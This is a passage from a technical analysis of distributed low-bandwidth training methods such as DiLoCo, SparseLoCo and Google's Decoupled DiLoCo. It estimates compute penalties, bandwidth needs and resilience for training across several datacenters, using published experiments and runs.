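| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 4 billion | 1.01 | 1.11 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 1.11 | not tested |

Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.5 for going from one copy to eight is therefore right for a model with about half a billion parameters and somewhat too high for the largest model tested with eight copies. The optimistic and pessimistic readings of the study are compatible because the penalty for eight sites shrinks as models grow but is still substantial at 2.4 billion parameters.

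A split between China and one other country may need only two sites, and the results are much better for two sites. The multiplier is at most 1.12 in this table and close to 1 for the two largest models. For models with at least 2.4 billion parameters, training with two copies took 3 to 4 percent less compute than ordinary training because of the outer update.

Horoi and colleagues found nearly the same gaps in independent experiments at two universities in Montréal. Their 512-million-parameter model ended 0.2 percent above ordinary training with two sites and 1.6 percent above it with eight. They also tested IsoLoCo, a better way to combine the sites' changes, which prevents a few dominant directions in the averaged update from outweighing the rest. By the same conversion, IsoLoCo reduced the multiplier for using eight sites instead of one from about 1.4 to about 1.2 at that model size.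 With two sites, where there was little to gain, the multiplier fell from 1.07 to 1.03.

### How far to trust the two-site figures

Multipliers of 1.00 and 1.06 reflect tiny differences in loss. For the 10-billion-parameter model, a change of 0.001 in the loss corresponds to about 1 percent of compute, and the choice of learning rate and batch size changed the loss by much more. Charles and colleagues predicted the best values for these settings in two ways. With one copy of the model, the two predictions led to losses of 2.086 and 2.103, a difference worth about 19 percent of compute. With two copies, they led to losses of 2.086 and 2.083. The experiments therefore show that the penalty for a second site is small, but they aren't precise enough to tell whether it is zero or several percent.

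Poor settings are also a practical risk, because a developer can search for the best settings on small models but can't repeat a frontier run dozens of times. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of copies and the interval between exchanges but hardly at all on model size, so a developer can find it using small models.

The conversion becomes less accurate for larger models. The fitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for ordinary training with 10 billion parameters, but the actual loss was 2.09. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, each further reduction in loss took more compute than the formula implies. Using the measured slope instead of the formula's raises the multiplier for four copies at 10 billion parameters from 1.11 to about 1.15. If this continues, closing the same percentage gap in loss will take more compute in a larger model.

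DiLoCo works well with larger batches, an advantage that the multiplier does not include. Based on the study's fits, the best total batch for two copies of a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times the best size for ordinary training. A developer can use the larger batch to run more chips at once or to make each step longer.

### How rarely the sites can exchange data

An exchange every 30 steps is still too frequent for a large model on a modest link. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that DeepSeek's V3 would need with steps of 20 seconds:

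| Exchange | For 50% utilisation | For 80% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 324 Gbps | 569 Gbps | 687 Gbps |
| Every 10 steps | 49 Gbps | 153 Gbps | 391 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 4.3 Gbps | 16 Gbps | 72 Gbps |
| Every 300 steps | 1.7 Gbps | 6.2 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo, which overlaps communication with computation and sends 4-bit values, needed about 4 Gbps to keep the chips busy almost all the time. Ordinary training needed about 1,000 Gbps. With these savings, a commercial connection could carry the traffic for training V3.

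But longer intervals make the copies drift further apart. Horoi and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight sites and lengthened the interval from 30 steps to 240. The loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008, which corresponds to about 50 percent more compute. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that long intervals hurt larger models less. Exchanging at every step gave the worst results, so shortening the interval doesn't always help DiLoCo, even when the link is fast enough.

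The total number of merges probably matters as well as the interval between them. Horoi and colleagues trained their small model for only about 6,800 steps, so sites merging every 240 steps did so fewer than 30 times. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 235,000 steps, by Epoch AI's estimate, so merging every 100 steps would mean more than 2,000 merges. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that too few merges held back their run with a 500-step interval. If they are right, long intervals should do less harm in a frontier run than they did in these short experiments.

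For two sites on a slow link, the most relevant result is Streaming DiLoCo's largest test. It trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters, which exchanged 4-bit values every 100 steps while training continued. The loss was 2.26, compared with 2.25 for ordinary training. That corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.1, but because both losses are rounded, it could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2. The same method was not tested with four copies at that size, but at 1 billion parameters, going from two copies to four raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.53. Making up that difference would take almost 30 percent more compute.

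### The distance to frontier models

The largest model in these controlled comparisons had 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, took about 260 times as much compute. Epoch AI's figures from December 2025 imply that the largest models of that time, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, some 50,000 times as many as the largest DiLoCo comparison. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so the gap will have widened since.

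*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find undeclared datacenters, notes that the exact overhead of DiLoCo at frontier scale is unknown. It estimates the overhead with a simulator, which predicts only a trivial increase in compute unless a run has many sites, little memory and a slow link. This agrees with the two-site results, but the simulator only extrapolates from the small experiments.

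A second gap is that all the models in the controlled comparisons were dense, while V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The simulations account for the extra data V3 would have to send, but not for how well its experts would learn. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so in a short round it may learn from much less text than the rest of the model, and its changes at different sites could conflict more. None of these experiments tested whether that happens.

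Larger DiLoCo runs exist, but they aren't enough by themselves to measure the compute penalty at that scale. For instance, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at sites around the world, but there was no equivalent single-site run to compare it with, so it can't provide a compute multiplier.

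## Training over the public internet: INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

INTELLECT-1 at least shows how long the exchanges take over ordinary internet connections between continents. Prime Intellect trained it over such connections for 42 days in October and November 2024, far longer than its earlier four-site test.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run in which each site was a single machine with eight H100s. The run started with 4 machines and grew to 14, in up to eight datacenters across North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty companies and volunteers contributed machines, and the links between the machines had a bandwidth of 0.5 to 4 Gbps.

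The sites used DiLoCo and exchanged data every 100 steps. Each site rounded the numbers in its pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8 before sending them. The sites added the numbers at full precision so that rounding errors wouldn't build up as the totals travelled round the ring. Sending a quarter of the data a hundredth as often cut traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

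### How long the exchanges took

Every round began with 38 minutes of computing. The exchange that followed took longer the further apart the machines were:

| Location of sites | Median exchange | Utilisation | MFU | Implied link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | none | 100% | 43.3% | none |
| US | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% | 1.4 Gbps |
| US and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% | 0.4 Gbps |
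| US, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% | 0.3 Gbps |

The utilisation figures agree with the formula for exposed communication. For the global ring, 2,280 seconds of computing and 469 of waiting give a utilisation of 82.9 percent, and the small difference from the reported figure comes from rounding. MFU fell in the same proportion, so waiting accounts for almost all the lost speed.

The link speeds in the last column are estimates based on the exchange times. At 1 byte for each of the model's 10 billion parameters, the pseudo-gradient is 80 gigabits. In a ring of 14 sites, each site sends almost twice that, about 149 gigabits. Dividing this by the exchange time gives 1.4 Gbps within the US and 0.3 Gbps for the global ring. The global figure is lower than the slowest connection the team lists. If only four sites took part in the US measurement, the US figure would be 1.2 Gbps.

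Synchronising two sites would have taken less time than synchronising 14, because each site would send its pseudo-gradient only once. At 0.3 Gbps, this would take about 250 seconds and give 90 percent utilisation.

INTELLECT-1 could use slow links largely because its sites were tiny. With batches of the same size, a site with 1,000 H100s would finish the 100 steps in 18 seconds instead of 38 minutes, but the exchange over the same link would take just as long, so utilisation would be much lower. To keep utilisation at 83 percent, the site would need a link 125 times as fast, or about 40 Gbps.

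The technical report isn't consistent about the waiting time. It gives the global MFU as both 36.0 and 36.2 percent, which hardly matters. More importantly, it gives the global exchange time as a median of 469 seconds and an average of about 10 minutes. Both can be right, because a few very slow exchanges raise the average more than the median. The average determines the total time a run loses, and 10 minutes would put global utilisation at 79 percent. Its statement that communication took only 2 to 10 percent of training time can't be right for the global ring, where even the median exchange took 17 percent.

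### Unstable links and lost machines

Exchange times within the US stayed fairly close to the median. In the global ring, some exchanges took up to twice the median, and one that long would reduce utilisation to 71 percent for that round. Fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, and one slow link holds up the entire ring. Prime Intellect therefore ran a background program that kept measuring the connections and looked for the order of sites that would make the ring's slowest link as fast as possible.

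The team's own communication library was part of the problem because it needed a private network, so all traffic went through a commercial VPN (a service that encrypts traffic and can route it through its own servers). The VPN was sometimes faster than the normal internet route and sometimes slower, but Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that overall it had become a bottleneck, especially between continents. The 0.3 Gbps is therefore a poor guide to the speed a developer could get from a leased line or better software.

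DiLoCo handled the loss of single machines well. Each machine sent a signal every 2 seconds, and the others removed it from the run after 6 seconds without one. If a machine failed during an exchange, the rest retried the exchange without it. But when 4 of 12 machines disappeared at once, training became less stable, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

Adding machines also caused delays. New machines could download the model while the others kept training, but this produced small jumps in the loss, so the team paused the whole run for the 30 to 60 minutes that each download took. The team added machines every few days, so the pauses probably added up to less than a day.

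The length of the run suggests that interruptions took up much more time than this. The final phase began at step 74,700, about 80 percent of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. With 38 minutes of computing and a median global exchange in each, those rounds would take 30 days, but the run took 42. The other 12 days could include restarts, repeated work and deliberate stops. This rough estimate puts availability at about 70 percent, so INTELLECT-1 may have lost more time to interruptions than to waiting for data.

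### How well INTELLECT-1 learned

There is no single-site run of the same model to compare with INTELLECT-1, so benchmarks have to serve as a rough check on how well it learned. The table compares it with two of Meta's first LLaMA models, which also trained on a trillion tokens. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

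| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scores between the two on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, as its size would suggest, but below both on HellaSwag. The training data could explain the low HellaSwag score as easily as DiLoCo could. More than half of INTELLECT-1's text came from a collection of educational web pages and a fifth was code, a very different mix from the one used for Meta's models. The scores rule out a severe penalty from DiLoCo, but a multiplier of 1.3 could easily go undetected.

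### Sending only the largest changes

Rounding each number to 8 bits still leaves a message for every parameter. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, define it as follows. After training alone for H steps, each site:

1. computes its pseudo-gradient Δ, as in DiLoCo;
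2. adds it to a store e of changes that it hasn't sent yet: e ← βe + Δ, with β = 0.95;
3. selects the k largest entries, positive or negative, in each block of 4,096 numbers and rounds them to 2 bits, which gives the message m;
4. subtracts the message from the store: e ← e − m;
5. averages the messages from all sites and updates the model: θ ← θ − α × average.

Storing what was left out of a message and adding it to later ones is called *error feedback*. Suppose a site can send only one of two numbers per round, and training changes the first by 0.10 and the second by 0.06 in every round. In the first round, the site sends 0.10 and stores 0.06. In the next, it keeps 95% of the stored value and adds the new change, which gives 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.117. This is larger than the first number's 0.10, so the site sends it (ignoring the rounding). The 0.06 left out of the first round is therefore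 sent one round late, with 5% lost.

The store also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both accumulate changes over many rounds. When Sarfi and colleagues added this selection to ordinary DiLoCo with its momentum still in place, the loss rose sharply, probably because the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that got through.

They tested SparseLoCo on a 512-million-parameter model with eight sites. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69. *Density* is the share of numbers that each site sends:

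| Steps between exchanges | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, best density | SparseLoCo, 1.56% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.76 | 2.70 (at 3.12%) | 2.74 |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.78 (at 12.5%) | 2.89 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 2.82 (at 25%) | 3.02 |

With a well-chosen density, SparseLoCo learned better than DiLoCo while sending far less data. Rounding the numbers it sent to 2 bits caused no measurable harm, but sending a random 3.12 percent of them instead of the largest 3.12 percent raised the loss substantially, from 2.70 to 2.98.

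The table also shows that the longer the sites trained alone, the more they had to send at each exchange to get the best result. In all three rows, the best density is equivalent to sending 0.2 to 0.25 percent of the parameters per training step. A developer therefore can't multiply the saving from rare exchanges by the saving from sparse messages and expect the model to learn equally well.

A larger test, with a 2-billion-parameter model, is more encouraging. SparseLoCo, at 6.25 percent density and with 16 sites exchanging updates every 50 steps, reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training and 2.37 for DiLoCo. Under Charles and colleagues' scaling formula, the gap between SparseLoCo and ordinary training converts to a compute multiplier of about 1.2, or between 1.1 and 1.3 given the rounding of the losses.

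Sarfi and colleagues also ran a test that the dense-only DiLoCo experiments had left out. They trained a small mixture-of-experts model with 645 million parameters, 273 million of them active per token:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.739 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% density | 2.741 |
| SparseLoCo, 1.56% density | 2.776 |
| DiLoCo | 2.803 |

DiLoCo's loss was 2.3 percent higher than with ordinary training, similar to the 2.6 percent gap for the dense 512-million-parameter model with an exchange every 15 steps. At this size, there is no sign that experts at different sites drift apart more than the rest of the model. This makes a severe problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 32 routed experts per layer and is about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's V3.

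### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 and about 15 percent as many as DeepSeek's V3.

Anyone with suitable hardware, usually a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, could take part. The organisers coordinated and paid the participants through a blockchain. They also ran a program that scored each site's update by how much it improved the model, which let them reject copied or faulty work. An average of 24.4 sites submitted updates in each round, but the run used at most 20 and an average of 16.9, so it discarded about 30 percent of them. The surplus let another site step in when one left. A developer that owns or rents both its sites wouldn't need the scoring and wouldn't waste its chips'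 work on discarded updates.

The sites sent 64 numbers from each block of 4,096, or 1.56 percent. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. Every 64 parameters therefore needed an average of 14 bits instead of 2,048 bits at 32 bits each, the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Compared with the usual 2 bytes per parameter for gradients, the compression is 73-fold. One site's update shrank to about 2 gigabytes.

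In each round, every site trained alone for 30 steps in a fixed 20-minute window, then uploaded its update to cloud storage and downloaded the others'. Lidin and colleagues report that this exchange took 70 seconds on average, with no site exceeding 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads, and that utilisation was 94.5 percent.

Those numbers are inconsistent. With 20 sites, each has to download 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each, or about 300 gigabits. At 500 megabits per second, that takes 10 minutes, and uploading takes another two and a half. Utilisation would then be between 62 and 66 percent, depending on how much the uploads and downloads overlap. The speeds may have been meant as megabytes per second, which would bring the exchange close to the reported time and mean the links carried about 4 Gbps. An earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model has the same mismatch,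 and the same correction would roughly resolve it.

The discrepancy hardly matters for a run with two sites, because each site would download only one update. That takes 32 seconds on a link that carries 500 megabits per second in each direction, so utilisation would be 97 percent. Sparse messages suit two sites especially well because the amount each site downloads grows with the number of sites. But Covenant-72B's sites were as small as INTELLECT-1's, and a large site would again need a proportionally faster link.

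The chips may also have worked inefficiently during the 20 minutes, despite the high utilisation. In each step, a site processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If it had eight B200s and needed the full window for its 30 steps, its MFU was only about 24 percent, compared with 43 percent for INTELLECT-1 excluding communication time. Either the software ran slowly, or faster sites finished early and spent the rest of the window waiting, which the utilisation formula counts as computing.

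### How well Covenant-72B learned

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary datacenters. WinoGrande, in the last row, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
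| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks in the full comparison and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It used slightly less compute than K2 and little more than half as much as LLaMA-2-70B, so training over the internet appears to have caused no penalty.

Better training data could be hiding a penalty, though. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, as the newsletter Import AI notes in *ImportAI 449*, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU also came entirely from a short final training phase on higher-quality data, including instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both of the other models. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, and Sarfi and colleagues consider an exact single-site comparison too expensive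 to be practical at this scale.

Internet training can also produce poor results. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2 on MMLU in the same evaluation, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing among the four answers.

The small controlled tests don't give a reliable estimate of Covenant-72B's penalty. At its density of 1.56 percent, meaning that a site sends one number in 64 at each exchange, the losses for the 512-million-parameter model correspond to a compute multiplier of about 1.5 with an exchange every 15 steps and about 4.5 with one every 50. Covenant-72B exchanged every 30 steps, which is between the two. But the test with the longer interval included only 49 exchanges, in which a site can send less than 80 percent of its parameters, so many changes never left the site. Covenant-72B had 6,190 exchanges, enough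 to send each parameter almost a hundred times on average. Its real penalty was therefore probably much smaller than 4.5, but there is no good way to say how much smaller.

The team also had to make adjustments during the run that it couldn't have foreseen from a small test. Fewer sites took part than planned, so the team extended the learning-rate schedule to reach the intended number of tokens. Late in training, the loss stopped falling properly, and the team fixed this by reducing the outer learning rate α from 1 to 0.65.

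### When the link is slower still

Links of 100 or 200 megabits per second, typical of home internet connections, are too slow for plain DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports utilisation of 36 percent at 100 megabits per second and 53 percent at 200, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight sites and an exchange every 100 steps. The utilisation figures come from a simulator, but the learning results were measured in real training runs.

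These figures are far below INTELLECT-1's 83 percent for two reasons. Each site had a single A100 and processed small batches, so it finished its 100 steps quickly. The researchers also left out compression to isolate the effect of other changes. At 100 megabits per second, an exchange took as much time as 180 training steps.

The study's remedy is to let training continue during the exchange. Each site begins the next round from its own updated copy of the model, before the average of all the copies has arrived. At the end of the round, the site applies its new changes to that average. Every copy has gone through the same number of updates, so none is out of date. However, the sites begin each round from slightly different points, so their copies differ more. An optional step reduces these differences by pausing training while random pairs of sites average their latest changes.

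After 30 billion tokens, the methods compared as follows at 200 megabits per second. The multipliers use the same rough conversion from loss to compute as before, and the efficiency figures ignore interruptions:

| Method | Perplexity | Utilisation | Compute multiplier | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 14.85 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 15.52 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.38 |
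| Overlap with pairwise averaging | 15.60 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Full overlap | 15.91 | 100% | 1.7 | 0.59 |

The method that learned least from each token made the best use of the chips, but they still got only about 60 percent as much done as they would have at one site. Waiting longer between exchanges was a worse solution. Exchanging every 500 steps raised DiLoCo's utilisation to 85 percent, but also raised its perplexity after 10 billion tokens from 18.65 to 22.67.

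With only two sites, averaging in pairs is the same as averaging across all sites, so only the method's full overlap would make a difference. It would let a developer keep training during a long exchange over a poor link, but the model would learn somewhat less well, and nobody has measured how much less for two sites.

### An internet run with a single-site reference

A more recent run has the comparison that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B lack. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 machines contributed by volunteers. Most were consumer graphics cards on home or office connections. During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

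The system divided the model's layers into a pipeline of seven stages, each with many interchangeable machines, so no single machine held the whole model. Avraham and colleagues made the pipeline work on slow, unreliable links by compressing the results passed between stages about a hundredfold and routing work around slow or failed machines. Machines in the same stage averaged a small share of their parameters from time to time while training continued.

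The loss closely tracked that of a centralised reference run, and the team describes the final gap as small. The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as a centralised H100 run. This figure measures only speed, so any penalty in learning would be additional. It also includes the slowdown from combining hundreds of different consumer cards that could go offline at any moment, which a developer with two professional datacenters would largely avoid.

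In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, learning got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in an exchange, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines. Similarly, INTELLECT-1, which used a different method, could replace machines one at a time but had to restart from a saved copy when a third of them dropped out together. In a run with two equal sites, a cut in the link between them would remove half the chips from an exchange.

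## Google's Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions

In April 2026, Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, a training system designed so that if half the chips are unavailable for an hour, the other half can keep training. It also removes the wait for the slowest site at each exchange.

The basic unit in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is a *learner*, a group of chips that holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own. A learner can occupy a whole site or part of one, so a run at two sites could have two learners or eight.

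### How the learners and the synchroniser work

A central program, the syncer, holds the shared parameters and the momentum of the outer update. It does only simple arithmetic, so Google runs it on ordinary processors, which are more stable than AI chips.

The software divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one of them at each step, so every fragment has its turn once in 24 steps. For each fragment, the process is as follows:

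1. Each learner trains on its own data and doesn't pause for any of the later stages. After every step it sends the syncer a short status message, which includes how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
3. The syncer waits a little longer for other learners. This extra time is the *grace window*.
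4. The syncer fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and takes a weighted average of their changes.
5. It applies the same kind of outer update as ordinary DiLoCo and sends the new fragment to all the learners.
6. Each learner replaces its own copy of the fragment when the new one arrives, about two steps after the exchange began.

Fragments and overlap come from Streaming DiLoCo. The new part is that the syncer can go ahead without some of the learners.

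The length of the grace window depends on how much of the overlap is left after the first report and the exchange. If a step takes 10 seconds, an overlap of two steps gives the syncer 20 seconds. If the first report takes 1 second to arrive and the exchange takes 9, the syncer can spend most of the remaining 10 seconds waiting for slower learners without leaving any chips idle. A slower link leaves less time to wait.

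The syncer weights each learner's changes by the number of tokens it has processed times its tokens per step. Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each. A second learner, half as fast, has taken 12 such steps and gets half the first learner's weight. A third has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of 500,000 tokens each. It has processed as many tokens as the second learner but gets only a quarter of the first learner's weight, because the formula treats work done in smaller batches as lower in quality.

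Google also changed how the syncer averages, because a plain average of almost unrelated changes shrinks as the number of learners grows. The syncer averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately, then multiplies the results. It still uses a plain average for the embeddings, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, the new method raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5. With eight learners it made little difference on text, so it probably matters even less with two.

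### When a learner is slow or missing

If a learner misses the grace window, the syncer gives it a weight of zero for that fragment and merges the other learners' updates. The learner can continue from slightly outdated parameters and catch up as new fragments arrive.

After a long outage its copy is too old for that, so the returning learner copies the current parameters and AdamW's running averages, together three times the size of the model, from a healthy learner. The healthy learner keeps training during the transfer, while the returning one stores any new fragments and applies them at the end. If the transfer takes more than 24 steps, the rest of the run has to wait.

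That limit is hard to meet for a large model on a slow link. At 2 bytes per number, a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would require a transfer of 32 terabits. With 20-second steps, 24 steps last 8 minutes, so the link would need to carry 67 Gbps. A 10 Gbps link would take 54 minutes. A site that had saved its own running averages could in principle fetch only the parameters, which are a third of the data.

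If the link between two healthy sites breaks, both keep training but can't merge their work. The syncer would continue with the learners it could still reach. The other site would train from an increasingly outdated copy of the model, and after a long outage it would probably have to discard that work and fetch the current model. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) proposes a different outer optimiser for Decoupled DiLoCo that accounts for the age of each update, but it's unclear how much this would help after hours of separation.

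Even so, a two-site run would lose much less time with Decoupled DiLoCo than in lockstep. If each site were up 97 percent of the time and the link 99 percent, Decoupled DiLoCo would keep about 96.5 percent of chip time useful, even if one site's work were lost whenever the link was down. Lockstep training would keep about 93 percent. These estimates exclude any waiting for recovery transfers.

### The run across four regions

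Google tested the system over real distances by training a dense 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, gives the network speed as 2 to 5 Gbps.

The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same datacenter. A recording of the chips' activity showed that each exchange finished within a single training step, so the learners didn't wait for data. This is good evidence that a real long-distance run can lose almost no time to waiting.

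Google's headline speedup is less informative. Douillard reports that the system trained the model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The research paper gives a speedup of more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because Google did not try to provide more than the minimum bandwidth.

The slow link explains most of that figure. At each step, Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments instead of the whole gradient. If one fragment takes almost a full step to send, the whole gradient would take almost 24 steps. For a 12-billion-parameter model and a ring of eight sites, exchanging the whole gradient would take 67 seconds at 5 Gbps and 3.4 seconds at 100 Gbps. A developer with the faster link would therefore gain much less from Decoupled DiLoCo.

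Google published no benchmark scores for the 12-billion-parameter model. The four-region run therefore measures speed, and the evidence on learning comes from other experiments.

### How much bandwidth the system needs

Google simulated the link speed needed to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model. The figures are in Gbps:

| Datacenters | Length of a step | Exchange at every step | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
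|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 s | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1 s | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 5 s | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The announcement compares bandwidths of 198 Gbps and 0.84 Gbps, a 236-fold difference. Decoupled DiLoCo accounts for a factor of about 60, and rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 accounts for the remaining factor of four.

These results are close to what a simple calculation gives. Each fragment has two steps in which to cross the link, so two sites need at least:

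bandwidth = size of the model in bits ÷ (24 × 2 × length of a step)

For the 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, the formula gives 1.7 Gbps at 16 bits, just below the simulated 1.9 Gbps. For a model the size of V3 with 20-second steps, it gives about 11 Gbps at 16 bits or 2.8 Gbps at 4 bits. A real link would need more capacity than this, because the formula leaves no time for a grace window.

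Google also measured how rounding affects learning in a 2-billion-parameter model with frequent simulated failures. Rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. SparseLoCo could use 2 bits, probably because its error feedback also carries rounding errors into later messages.

### Simulated failures on 1.2 million chips

The goodput figures also come from a simulator. At the same failure rate as in the 150,000-chip simulation, a run with 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. An *elastic* run pauses for some tens of seconds to reorganise, then continues without the broken group of chips, which returns after a random delay.

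| Simulated chips | Lockstep, not elastic | Lockstep, elastic | 2 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% |

The announcement compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The elastic run, at 58 percent, is a fairer baseline because Google already trains that way.

A run with several learners has about the same goodput as an elastic lockstep run with only as many chips as one learner. For example, eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total match a lockstep run with 150,000. A developer with two sites could therefore reduce losses from ordinary chip failures by dividing each site into several learners. But in the dense-model study by Charles and colleagues, eight copies learned less efficiently than two, so the extra learners could waste some of the compute they save.

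In the simulation, using eight learners raises goodput from 88 to 98 percent at 150,000 chips. Few developers need protection at that scale, and the gain is smaller for smaller runs. The simulator treats chip failures as independent, so its figures don't include a power cut that shuts down a whole site.

### Does the model still learn as well?

To test how failures affect learning, Google trained real models with simulated faults. A program generated a list of events, such as a learner stopping at one step and returning at another, and the training software followed it. This let a few thousand physical chips simulate more than a million. Replaying a recorded list also reproduces a run exactly, which makes asynchronous training easier to debug.

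In the following tests, Google used eight learners and no simulated failures. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks, with the result for ordinary training first in each pair:

| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary / Decoupled | Images: ordinary / Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2B | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| Dense, 5B | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
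| Dense, 9B | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |
| Dense, 5B | 1 trillion | 70.1 / 69.8 | 58.7 / 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8B active | 170 billion | 68.4 / 67.9 | 54.9 / 55.1 |

(For the 2-billion-parameter model, one table in the paper gives averages that don't match its own scores. The averages here do.)

Google concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches ordinary training at every size. That is fair for text, but its image scores were lower in all three of the shorter dense runs. At 5 billion parameters the gap was 2.1 points, which is larger than the differences between ordinary trillion-token runs of the same model with different failure rates (up to 0.9 points). The gap disappeared in the trillion-token comparison.

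Longer training also helped the 2-billion-parameter model. Decoupled DiLoCo trailed by 0.7 points on text after 26 billion tokens, but led by 0.3 after 260 billion and by 0.4 after 1.3 trillion. This result fits what Jaghouar and colleagues suspected, that too few merges had held back their DiLoCo runs.

Failures did little additional harm. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images with failures at the rate of a 1.2-million-chip run. With two learners, the setup most relevant to a two-site run, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 55.1 on text without failures, the same as ordinary training, and 54.4 with them.

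The mixture-of-experts model in the table scored about the same as with ordinary training, even though such models have to spread tokens fairly evenly among their experts and each learner can balance only its own tokens. Google reports a similar result for a model with 3.8 billion active parameters. These results are encouraging for models like V3, though V3 is much larger, with 37 billion active parameters.

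These benchmarks can't detect a modest compute penalty. For the 2-billion-parameter model, going from 260 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens raised the ordinary text score by 2.7 points. At that rate, a difference of 0.3 points corresponds to about 20 percent more compute. The results therefore rule out a large compute multiplier, but a multiplier of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from 1.0.

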